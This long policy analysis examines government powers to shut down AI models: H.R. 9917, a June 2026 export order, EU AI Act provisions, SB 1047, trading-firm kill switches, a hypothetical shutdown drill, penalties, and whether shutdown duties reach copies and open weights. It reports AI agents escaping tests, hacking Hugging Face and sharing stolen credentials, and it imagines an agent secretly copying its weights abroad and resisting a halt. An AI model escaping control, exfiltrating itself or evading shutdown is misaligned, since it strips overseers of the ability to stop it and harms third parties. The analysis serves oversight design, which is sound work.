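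The court is therefore the main safeguard. Federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, and H.R. 9917 doesn't remove that power. Judges may be reluctant to use it within a few days, on classified evidence, when the government is warning of catastrophe. The bill also lets only the company that received the order petition and seek review. After the June suspension, it was a customer, Legion, that went to court. A developer that needs the government's goodwill may decide not to challenge an order, and its customers would then need another legal route.

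The most serious omission is that the bill does not specify when a shutdown order expires or what a company must do to have it lifted. A company could repair the fault within a week and still be waiting for permission to restart months later.

### The export order of June 2026

The order to Anthropic came from export-control law, which was written mainly for goods. The government did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that its most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one to deny a product to every foreign national in the world.

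The letter could reach foreign nationals inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting it to the engineer's home country. Whether using a hosted model counts as receiving technology is much less certain. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguished among controls on the weights, on dangerous outputs and on any access at all:

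- Weights fit the export rules best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mostly have affected Anthropic's own foreign staff.
- Some outputs might qualify, because the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks.
- A ban on all foreign access is the hardest to justify, since export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. In January 2026, the House thought it necessary to pass a bill extending the controls to remote access.

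Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the government's legal case plausible on its face. A ban on all access might be lawful as a precaution if Anthropic's safeguards could not prevent the dangerous outputs, but the company and the government disagreed about whether they could.

Legion went further in its lawsuit. According to Rasser, the company argued on 23 June that the order exceeded every law that might have authorised it. One of its arguments used the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court had relied on the doctrine in February when it struck down tariffs the president had imposed under emergency powers. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

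The practical objections apply however a court would rule. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, pointed out that officials can track a machine by its serial number and inspect it at its stated location, while using a hosted model requires only an account. A foreign user can disguise their location, and an American can pass on the answers. An export order is therefore a poor way to keep a model's help from a determined attacker. The order worked as a shutdown only because Anthropic had no other way to comply.

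H.R. 9917 would be better on this point because it would let the government order what it actually wants. But it would not repeal the export power, so a government that found the bill's conditions inconvenient could still send another letter under that power, unless Congress or the courts prevented it.

### The European Commission's power over models

The European Union's AI Act already deals with models directly. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could use its enforcement powers from 2 August.

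The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with this request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The procedure suits a slow danger better than a sudden one. The Commission can evaluate the model, hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and make the provider's promises binding instead of ordering anything. Providers normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure, although it can shorten this in urgent cases.

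Oddly, the article sets a looser standard for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model than for requesting that a provider reduce a risk. To make that request, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition, only the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". The EU's courts also require measures to be proportionate, so the Commission could not in practice recall a model for a trivial breach, but the article gives a company little idea of what would justify a recall.

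| | H.R. 9917, if enacted | Export order of June 2026 | Article 93 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Condition | A covered incident has occurred | The department published none | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Strongest measure | Shutting the model down | Barring all foreign nationals without a licence | Withdrawing or recalling the model |
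| Hearing before the decision | None required | None required, though officials and Anthropic talked beforehand | Normally at least ten working days |

Article 93 concerns the European market. A provider could withdraw a model from every customer in the EU and keep running it in Texas. The withdrawal would not help much if the danger were an agent attacking European companies over the internet.

The Act's exclusion for research also resembles the American bill's exclusion for testing. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's exclusion puts such tests beyond the law's reach. If they are right, the Commission and the Secretary of Homeland Security could both lack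 power over the same kind of incident.

### Who should decide, and by what standard

Hardly anyone in this debate defends the way the government acted in June. The disagreement is over what should replace it.

Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process". Connor Leahy, US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, argued more broadly that the government must be able to shut AI systems down "when they threaten national security". The best argument for both positions is that a company shouldn't be the only judge of a danger that falls on other people. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI's test continued, and a bank's customers would have no say if an agent were attacking the bank.

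The June order is the best reply to Leahy. The government cited "national security", and Anthropic said the letter didn't explain the concern. R Street warned that such an order gives any later administration a tool to use against a company it finds inconvenient. It noted that the government had already tried to exclude Anthropic from federal work after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also said the technique in Amazon's report worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which remained available.

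None of this proves retaliation, since the government had a specific warning from a credible company and may have acted on the model it had heard about. But people outside the government could not tell a sincere emergency from a grudge, and a well-designed power would let them. H.R. 9917 would partly do this, because the Secretary would have to identify one of four kinds of incident and defend that finding in court. The officials the Secretary must consult all serve the same president, however, so they aren't much of a check on a political decision.

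Rozenshtein argued that if Washington is going to switch models on and off, Congress has to provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". He noted that, only days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models. Amodei wanted that power to depend on a third-party assessment, with protection against favouritism. H.R. 9917 requires no outside assessment. There may be no time for one before a shutdown, since OpenAI's agents passed around stolen credentials within half an hour of extracting them. That justifies acting first, but it doesn't justify omitting an independent review of the evidence afterwards.

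Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, offered the most detailed alternative. He proposed a new agency that would review the strongest models for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a claim before imposing a temporary restriction, and would then have to obtain independent confirmation and publish a written decision within 30 days. If the agency missed a deadline, the restriction would lapse. Under H.R. 9917, a restriction stays in force if the Secretary fails to answer a petition, so Rasser's rule is better for a company that has done nothing wrong.

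Critics fear that the companies such an agency regulates would come to control it, a problem known as capture. Rasser replied that the June shutdown was already a case of capture, because Amazon's private report had been enough to set it off. He is right that the informal system was at least as vulnerable. The new agency could still give in to pressure, though fixed terms for its leaders and public funding would help.

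The larger doubts are about speed and money. Rasser said 72 hours would be enough because the agency would already have tested the model before release and would only need to check one new claim. But an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face might not have been tested this way. The government's existing testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had roughly 30 staff and about $30 million in total funding since 2024. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, but evaluating a model on an agreed schedule is easier than deciding within 72 hours whether to withdraw it worldwide.

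It is also unclear whether CISA is the right agency. Kristoffersen (2026) cautioned in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* that the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about difficult policy choices. CISA knows how to deal with an AI agent that breaks into networks, but it has much less reason to know whether a model's medical advice has killed ten people, which would also be a covered incident. The usual argument for CISA is that it already works with the power companies and water utilities that a shutdown might affect, and a new agency would take years to build those relationships.

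Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained that lawmakers have left "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. This is a fair description of the political debate. H.R. 9917 does specify who could order a shutdown, and its list of incidents is a serious attempt to define when one would be justified. It is weakest on what would be turned off, because it never defines a shutdown.

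Others reject the power altogether. Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, called it "sweeping" and predicted serious harm to competition and security. The revenue threshold weakens the competition argument because it exempts small companies, though CISA could change the threshold. The objection that the power is sweeping is stronger, because it takes little for an incident to count as loss of control.

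The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll shows strong support for making companies able to stop their systems, but it is much weaker evidence that voters want a cabinet secretary to order a shutdown.

### Where the federal bills stand

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed a kill switch bill from John Kennedy, a proposal from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Senators expected none of the three to advance.

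Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, a shortcut that a single objection can block, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, reported on 16 September that Paul, a fellow Republican, had objected. Paul cited the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, as Bolt (2026) recounted with approval in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*. Two weeks later, another Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Both episodes show that a kill switch bill is unlikely to pass quickly without a full Senate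 vote, though they don't show how such a vote would go.

Even if Lieu gets the House vote he wants before January, he therefore faces a second obstacle. In November he asked the industry whether it would rather have AI regulated by the federal government or by "50 states". H.R. 9917 doesn't override state safety laws, and Bloomberg Government reported that Lieu would reject any bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

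That puts him at odds with the FRONTIER Act, as Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. Their bill would have barred states from imposing new rules on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not obviously have stopped California from requiring a kill switch, but it might have blocked a requirement that outside auditors check it. Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place.

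According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the revised FRONTIER Act is one of three main proposals in Congress, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

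Blocking a model is easiest before anyone depends on it, so these bills could prevent some emergencies that H.R. 9917 would only let the government respond to. The evaluators might also have noticed OpenAI's agents weeks before the company acted. But if a regulator misjudges a model and approves it, the company still needs a working way to withdraw it from thousands of customers, which a legal power to block does not by itself provide. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also not take effect for 18 months.

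## How compliance is shown

If a developer claims that it could withdraw its model from every customer within an hour, a regulator may be unable to check the claim until it orders a withdrawal. A stop button on a program that ranks job applicants raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The EU AI Act relies mainly on documents that the provider writes itself. SB 1047 would have added an outside auditor, and the AI Kill Switch Act leaves most of the checking until after an emergency order. None of these texts expressly requires a company to practise a shutdown, although European securities law has required trading firms to test their emergency controls every year since 2018.

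### The provider's own file

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must write technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's design requirements. It must also give the deployer instructions for use. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, explains that the technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures, which include the stop control, and that the instructions must give deployers what they need to carry out their part of the oversight. For the program that ranks job applicants, the documentation might record what happens to a half-scored application when a recruiter presses stop. The instructions would tell the recruiter where to find the button and what to do next.

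The provider must keep the documentation for ten years. The Digital Omnibus simplified these duties for small and medium-sized companies and for slightly larger "small mid-caps", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A shorter form saves a small company work, but it gives a regulator less information if the regulator doubts that the stop button works.

Most providers also assess their own compliance. Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider of a recruitment program or a water controller checks its own system, signs a declaration and puts the system on the market. Nobody outside the company has to test a water controller's stop button before a town relies on the controller. A market surveillance authority can demand the file later, but will probably do so only after a complaint or an accident. Some other systems need a check by a notified body, an independent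 testing organisation that a government has authorised. These are mainly some biometric systems and AI in products that already need such a check, such as many medical devices.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, on risk management, comes closest to requiring a trial of the stop control. Providers must test a high-risk system before sale to ensure that it meets the design requirements, which include human oversight. A provider that never tried the stop control would find it hard to argue that it had done this, but one successful halt in the provider's office would probably be enough. Article 9 doesn't require a customer, such as a water utility, to repeat the test with its own pumps and night shift, where the handover is most likely to go wrong.

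### The unfinished standard on human oversight

A provider can show compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity. An authority that doubts the stop control then has to show why the system falls short despite meeting the standard. A provider can comply without the standard, but it has to argue from the general wording of Article 14.

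No such standard exists yet for human oversight. In December 2025, AESIA expected a document called prEN 18229-1 to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and VDE still described it that way in February. By May, the committee had narrowed it to logging, as shown on the title page of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible for the work. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published the English version on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

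The new draft could fill some of the gaps in Article 14. Its table of contents, which DIN has published, lists a clause on the "reaction timeframe" and another on cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. The timeframe clause may be the most useful part, since Article 14 sets no time limit. The draft also sorts oversight into reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. Reviewing afterwards might be enough for some of the ranking program's work, but it would come too late to stop a pump from bursting a main.

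The clause on "safe state transition" is short, sharing a page with the clauses on overriding and reversing an output, while the rules on remote biometric identification take up about three pages. The only clause with "testing" in its title concerns automation bias, so any test of the halt would have to appear under another heading.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) called for standards with test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. For a stop control, such a criterion could simply be a maximum number of seconds between pressing the button and reaching a safe state, with the provider setting the number for each type of system. The decision gave the standards bodies until 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, and they missed the deadline by more than a year. The request expires on 28 February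 2027, so the Commission may have to renew it.

CEN and CENELEC have since shortened the procedure for delayed drafts. A draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry skips the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If this applies to the oversight draft, a comment made in September that the safe-state clause lacked a test might not be addressed until the second edition.

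CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written for the AI Act. The standard covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures for keeping its systems compliant. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. Providers can therefore already rely on a presumption that their procedures comply, but not that their stop controls work. If the oversight standard also took three months to go from adoption to citation, the standards bodies would have to adopt it by the end of August 2027 for it to be ready when the first high-risk duties begin that December.

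The finished standard could also reduce outside checking. The provider of a biometric system can generally choose to assess itself if it has applied harmonised standards in full, but otherwise needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. Allowing self-assessment is reasonable only if the standard is demanding enough to replace an outside check.

Meanwhile, providers can borrow from international documents. In 2024, ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, published TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of AI systems. It covers observing a system's state, transferring control between the system and a person, and verifying that the transfer works. A water utility needs something similar when it hands its pumps back to an older controller. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) is draft guidance on human oversight, and its comment period ended in February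 2026. Neither document gives a provider the European presumption of conformity, and the Commission's request allows European standards to build on international standards only where the international standards are compatible with the Act.

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems are of limited help in showing compliance. They discuss human oversight, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, but they are about which systems are high-risk. A provider that already knows its system is high-risk needs to know what evidence would satisfy an inspector.

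### A ticked box or a timed halt

AESIA's guide is more practical. It lists 32 items of documentation for human oversight, the last of which is a description, in the provider's technical and user manuals, of the mechanism or procedure for interrupting the system. The deployer should have its own documents on the system's level of autonomy and the procedure that goes with it. The system should also record the action it proposed and the action the person in charge finally took. Unlike a manual, this record would let an inspector see whether anyone at the supermarket had ever overruled the ranking program.

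The guide also makes the deployer responsible for acceptance tests, the trials a customer runs before accepting new software. These should confirm that the system supports the Act's requirements. AESIA does not describe a test for the stop control, but a supermarket could add one by loading 50 invented applications, pressing stop halfway through, and checking that the program sends no more rejections and can list which applicants it has scored. This test would take an afternoon and would be worth repeating after each major update.

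Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warned that compliance checks could become box-ticking. One item on their hypothetical checklist is "There is a stop button". An auditor can verify that in a minute without learning whether anyone would use the button in time. They contrasted this with empirical testing, in which the people responsible for oversight watch a system for a set period while researchers record whether these overseers notice errors and intervene when they should.

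They also acknowledged that empirical tests need specialists in psychology or in how people use computers, and that results from a hospital may not apply to a bank. Somebody also has to decide whether to repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. They suggested starting with a checklist and testing empirically where its results are unclear. They noted that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choice afterwards.

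Their proposal makes good sense for automation bias, which is hard to measure, but it is probably too cautious for the stop control. A test can establish whether a system halted and how many seconds it took, while a person's understanding of the system's limits is open to debate. A regulator could require a timed halt from every provider at little cost and keep the expensive studies of human attention for systems that can injure someone.

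### California's auditor and signature

SB 1047 would have given outsiders much more to examine. The final text from the California Legislature required developers to publish their safety and security protocols, with redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets or other confidential information. The Attorney General could have requested the full version. The protocols would have included the conditions for a full shutdown, so a journalist or a rival could have compared different companies' conditions unless they were redacted.

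From 1 January 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and would have reported any failure to comply, including a failure to maintain the shutdown capability. The report, signed by the lead auditor, would also have assessed the company's internal controls. The state would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for audits, so in the first year auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow, and hardly anybody had audited a model shutdown before.

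The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would then have signed an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The statement had to describe how the signatory had checked compliance, including any testing. Executives would therefore have had a strong reason to order a shutdown test before signing, since they would otherwise have had to report that none was done.

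The bill did not require developers to test their shutdown capability by stopping a model. An auditor could have read the shutdown plan, interviewed the engineers and inspected the software without anyone ever running such a test. Developers did have to record their tests of whether a model could cause critical harm in enough detail for others to repeat them, but no similar rule applied to shutdown.

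The developer needed the shutdown capability before training began, but its first signed statement was not due until 30 days after it put the model to public, commercial or other practical use. A model that the company was only training and testing therefore needed no statement, although the annual audit would still have applied. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model of this kind.

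Employees might have been the best source of evidence. An engineer usually knows whether the shutdown script has worked since the last reorganisation, which an annual auditor may not think to ask about. The bill prohibited developers from stopping staff from reporting a suspected breach to the Attorney General or punishing them for it, and required an anonymous channel for complaints inside the company.

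### Checking after the order

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, leaves it to CISA to specify how a company should prove its shutdown capability in advance. CISA would have to write the rules within 90 days of enactment and renew them every year. It could probably require regular drills, because a company can hardly be sure it is maintaining a capability it never tests. But the bill doesn't mention drills, outside auditors or signed statements, and a company that wanted less supervision could argue that Congress left them out on purpose.

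Unlike European standards, the bill's voluntary standards would not give a company that followed them a presumption of compliance with the law. The company might still cite its use of the standards as a sign of good faith, which the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider when setting a penalty.

The bill's requirements are much stricter once the Secretary has ordered a shutdown. After the company confirms that it has carried out the order, CISA must verify this through an audit, the system's telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. It could also subpoena documents and testimony. Requiring verification is wise, because in July OpenAI believed it had stopped a whole family of models when one version was still running. But a check at this stage can only reveal that the stop has failed, which is too late to repair it before the emergency.

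The 30-day correction rule makes this worse. A minor violation, or a "technical defect" that leads to a violation, doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is fair for small faults and gives companies a reason to fix them. But the rule doesn't limit how serious a technical defect may be, and it covers the bill's entire new section, including emergency orders. If the Secretary ordered a shutdown and the command failed because of a programming error, a developer that took 29 days to fix the error could argue that it had committed no violation.

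The grace period also starts only when a company discovers a fault. A company that finds a fault in a March drill has until April to correct it, while one that runs no drills may not discover the same fault for years. Congress could fairly simply reverse this incentive to avoid testing by limiting the grace period to faults that companies find through their own tests and excluding any that show up during an emergency order.

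Outsiders would see little of this evidence, because nonpublic information that a company submits under the bill is exempt from freedom of information laws. Secrecy is useful because a report on how a shutdown failed would also help someone who wanted to sabotage one. But a hospital choosing between two developers couldn't find out which had a working stop. CISA could publish a bare result, such as the date of the last successful test, without revealing how the mechanism works.

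### The kill switch in algorithmic trading

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms that trade securities by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can, as an emergency measure, immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they are connected to. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client was responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality or be in direct contact at all times with those who do.

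The regulation also requires the firm to review its trading systems, controls and continuity arrangements each year and write a validation report. Risk managers draft the report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any weaknesses it found.

As part of this exercise, the firm must test whether its systems and emergency controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand heavy traffic. The test uses twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months, so a peak of 40,000 messages a second means testing at 80,000. This is useful because a stop that works in light traffic may fail when a runaway program is flooding the same network. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, which is the financial equivalent of reaching a safe state.

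On 1 August 2012, the American firm Knight Capital installed new software for sending customers' orders to the stock market, but a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an old, defective function on that server started running again when the market opened. It kept sending orders to buy and sell shares after the customers' requests had been filled.

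While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. It traded more than 397 million shares and was left with billions of dollars in unwanted positions. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of them.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading had gone wrong, Knight's engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still running. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which reactivated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses.

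Kill functionality cancels only orders that are still waiting, so it would not have reversed any completed trades. It could have reduced the damage if somebody had used it early. If losses had built up evenly, a halt after five minutes would have limited Knight's loss to about $51 million. A drill would also have taught the engineers to stop first and look for the cause afterwards, which is hard to learn while the firm is losing $10 million a minute.

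The Knight case also shows that a signed certification can fall short of what the law requires. US rules required Knight's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's risk controls complied with the law, but the SEC found that the 2012 document did not certify this. SB 1047's signed statement would have had the same weakness if nobody at the Attorney General's office had read it closely.

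Showing compliance is easier for trading firms than for AI developers in one respect, because a firm can check its halt against the exchange's records of open orders. A developer that has shut down a model has no such counterparty and has to gather the evidence itself.

### A drill for a hosted model

Suppose a developer practises shutting down a model that serves a hospital's transcription service, a bank's help desk and a furniture maker's purchasing agent. It warns its customers and schedules the drill for 2 a.m. on a Sunday. It sets a pass mark of ten minutes beforehand, because afterwards it would be tempted to choose one it had met. It also sets up test accounts that send the model a short request every second through each known route, so it can see exactly when each one stops answering.

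| What the developer measures | Invented result | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Last output from the main data centres | 2:06 | Long answers were still finishing |
| Last output from any copy | 2:31 | Traffic software took the halt for a breakdown and started three backup copies at 2:09 |
| Sessions still open at 2:15 | 240 of 60,000 | They came through a cloud company that had not closed its route |
| Credentials still valid at 2:15 | 12 | They belonged to staff tools that nobody had put on the list |
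| Dependent services | The hospital switched models in 40 seconds, the bank showed an error message, and the purchasing agent reported orders it had not placed | Only the hospital had tested its backup |

The full shutdown took 31 minutes, but a developer that measured only its main data centres would report six minutes and declare the drill a success. The three backup copies ran for 22 minutes before anyone noticed, and if each gave two answers a second, they produced 7,920 answers in that time. The 12 credentials did no harm that night because no model was left running, but an agent that had obtained one could have used it as soon as a copy restarted.

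The purchasing agent's false reports may be the most useful result. The developer could not have found them from its own servers, so it has to ask customers what happened.

The developer corrects these faults and repeats the drill a month later. This time the last output comes at 2:08, and by 2:10 every session has closed and no credential works. This is good evidence that the commands work, the right people have permission to use them, and the cloud company responds. Most failures in an emergency are likely to be mundane, such as an expired password or a forgotten server, and drills find these well.

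The drill does not test the decision to shut down, because everyone knew the shutdown would start at two o'clock. A scheduled drill would not have revealed OpenAI's weakness on 27 June, when on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. The developer could instead send its night shift a realistic alert without warning and see whether anyone pauses a test system. The drill also uses a model that is behaving normally, so it does not test whether the developer could stop an agent that has gained administrator access and is trying to keep itself running, or programs that agents have left on other companies' servers.

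The developer can also miss copies that nobody has listed. It sends requests only through routes it knows, so a forgotten version on a research server will not show up in the results. One solution, similar to AESIA's forced error mode, is to have a colleague secretly start an extra copy the week before. The team passes only if it finds and stops that copy too. Checking which servers are still drawing a lot of power would also help, since a busy chip uses electricity even if the copy running on it is unlisted.

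Developers can reasonably object that a full drill interrupts hospitals and banks. Stopping one region at a time would be less disruptive, but traffic would move to the other regions by design, so the drill wouldn't show whether the developer could prevent that in a real shutdown. Retiring an old model allows a better test. Customers have already had notice to move, so the developer can switch the model off everywhere at once and time the shutdown. Fewer people will be using the model by then, which makes the test easier than a real emergency but also means it causes almost no disruption.

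One drill a year would probably not be enough for a company that changes its models and servers every few weeks. The trading rules combine the annual review with tests before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm. An AI developer could likewise test the stop before each major release and hold a larger exercise once a year.

### What the penalties amount to

H.R. 9917 would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day for most violations, such as having no shutdown capability, and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions, which include the duty to carry out an order. The larger penalty is less severe than it sounds when compared with a large developer's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $185 million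 a day, so a $20 million daily penalty would equal about two and a half hours of revenue.

An order would usually affect one model rather than the whole business. Counting only revenue, defying the order would be cheaper than obeying it if that model brought in more than about 11% of the company's revenue. But obeying would also save the cost of running the model. If running costs consumed 60% of the model's revenue, the break-even point would rise to about 27%. A company's leading model could easily exceed either figure.

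The fixed amount is a much heavier burden for smaller companies. A company that barely met the bill's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would earn about $1.4 million a day, and a $20 million penalty would be more than 14 times that. Congress could instead set the penalty as a share of revenue, as the EU does.

Under the EU AI Act, fines for breaching the high-risk rules, including Article 14, have the same ceiling as those for general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower of the two. Three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. SB 1047 set its maximum as a share of the cost of the computing power used for training. The table applies these maximums to an imaginary company that earns $185 million a day and has spent $1 billion on computing power to train its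 model.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | For this company | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover | About $2 billion | 11 days |
| SB 1047, first violation | 10% of training cost | $100 million | 13 hours |
| SB 1047, later violation | 30% of training cost | $300 million | 39 hours |
| H.R. 9917, no shutdown capability | $2 million a day | $730 million after a year | 4 days |
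| H.R. 9917, defying an order | $20 million a day | $600 million after 30 days | A little over 3 days |

SB 1047's percentage-based penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Without such harm or threat, a developer with no working shutdown would have faced an injunction and perhaps legal costs. The EU's fines do not depend on harm, but an authority would first have to find out that the stop control was missing.

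Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary could impose a penalty of $20 million a day on a company after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Secretary could also refer the company to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to enforce the order even before a violation had occurred. Executives who ignored the court's order would risk being held in contempt, which is probably a stronger deterrent for a very rich company than the daily penalty.

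Knight paid the SEC $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident had cost it. The fine hardly mattered, because the firm had lost its own money and needed a rescue from investors within days. An AI developer's accident may instead mostly harm others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion. A developer that expects others to bear most of the damage has less reason to pay for drills unless the law makes skipping them expensive.

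## Whether the duty follows copies, modified versions and open weights

A developer can practise stopping only the copies of its model that it can reach. Other copies may be running on a customer's servers, on a stranger's computer or on a machine that nobody can find. Whether a stop mandate applies to those copies depends on the wording of each law.

Suppose a developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of $300 million, and earns $2 billion a year by selling access to it over the internet. Five copies exist:

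1. The developer runs the first on its own servers.
2. A bank runs the second on servers it rents from a cloud company, under a licence it negotiated with the developer, so that its customers' data stays in its own hands.
3. The furniture maker downloaded the third after the developer published the weights, and runs it unchanged in the basement.
4. A software firm spent $50,000 fine-tuning the fourth and sells it under the firm's own name as a program that ranks job applicants.
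5. An AI agent made the fifth before publication, by copying the weights to a server it had rented abroad under a false name. Nobody knows who operates it now, or whether anyone does.

### How "controlled by a developer" entered SB 1047

The California Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024. Over those months, it narrowed the shutdown duty from every copy of a model, on anyone's computer, to the copies the developer controlled.

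The drafters seem at first to have had only hosted models in mind. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described the duty simply as the capability to carry out "a full shutdown or a 'kill switch'". The California Legislature's version of 16 April defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The bill counted any individual, company or association as a person, so the literal wording covered copies on anyone's computers, including those in private homes.

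Open-source developers objected that a duty to shut down downloaded copies would be impossible to meet. The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies, universities and researchers, pointed out in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that developers no longer control a model once a third party has downloaded it. The group wanted lawmakers to work out how a shutdown switch could function in open source before requiring one.

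The objection is technically sound. A file of weights cannot check whether its developer still permits it to run. The software that runs the weights could, but whoever has the weights also chooses the software and can delete the check. A developer could instead train the model to stop working when a secret phrase appears in its input, but the developer could not send that phrase to a copy on someone's private computer, and a little fine-tuning might remove the response anyway.

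State senator Scott Wiener (2024), who wrote the bill, replied on 20 May in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the duty applied only while a model was in its original developer's possession and ended once the developer had open-sourced it. He said his office had "deliberately crafted" the bill that way, but the text still referred to "a person" on that date. The critics had not misread the wording, although one could argue that "a person" always meant the developer, since only developers had the duty.

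The California Legislature replaced those words on 5 June. In the new version, a full shutdown applied to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster (a very large group of linked machines, such as a cloud company's data centre). It also excluded any model used under a licence that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately, such as an open licence, which offers everyone the same terms. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusions were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

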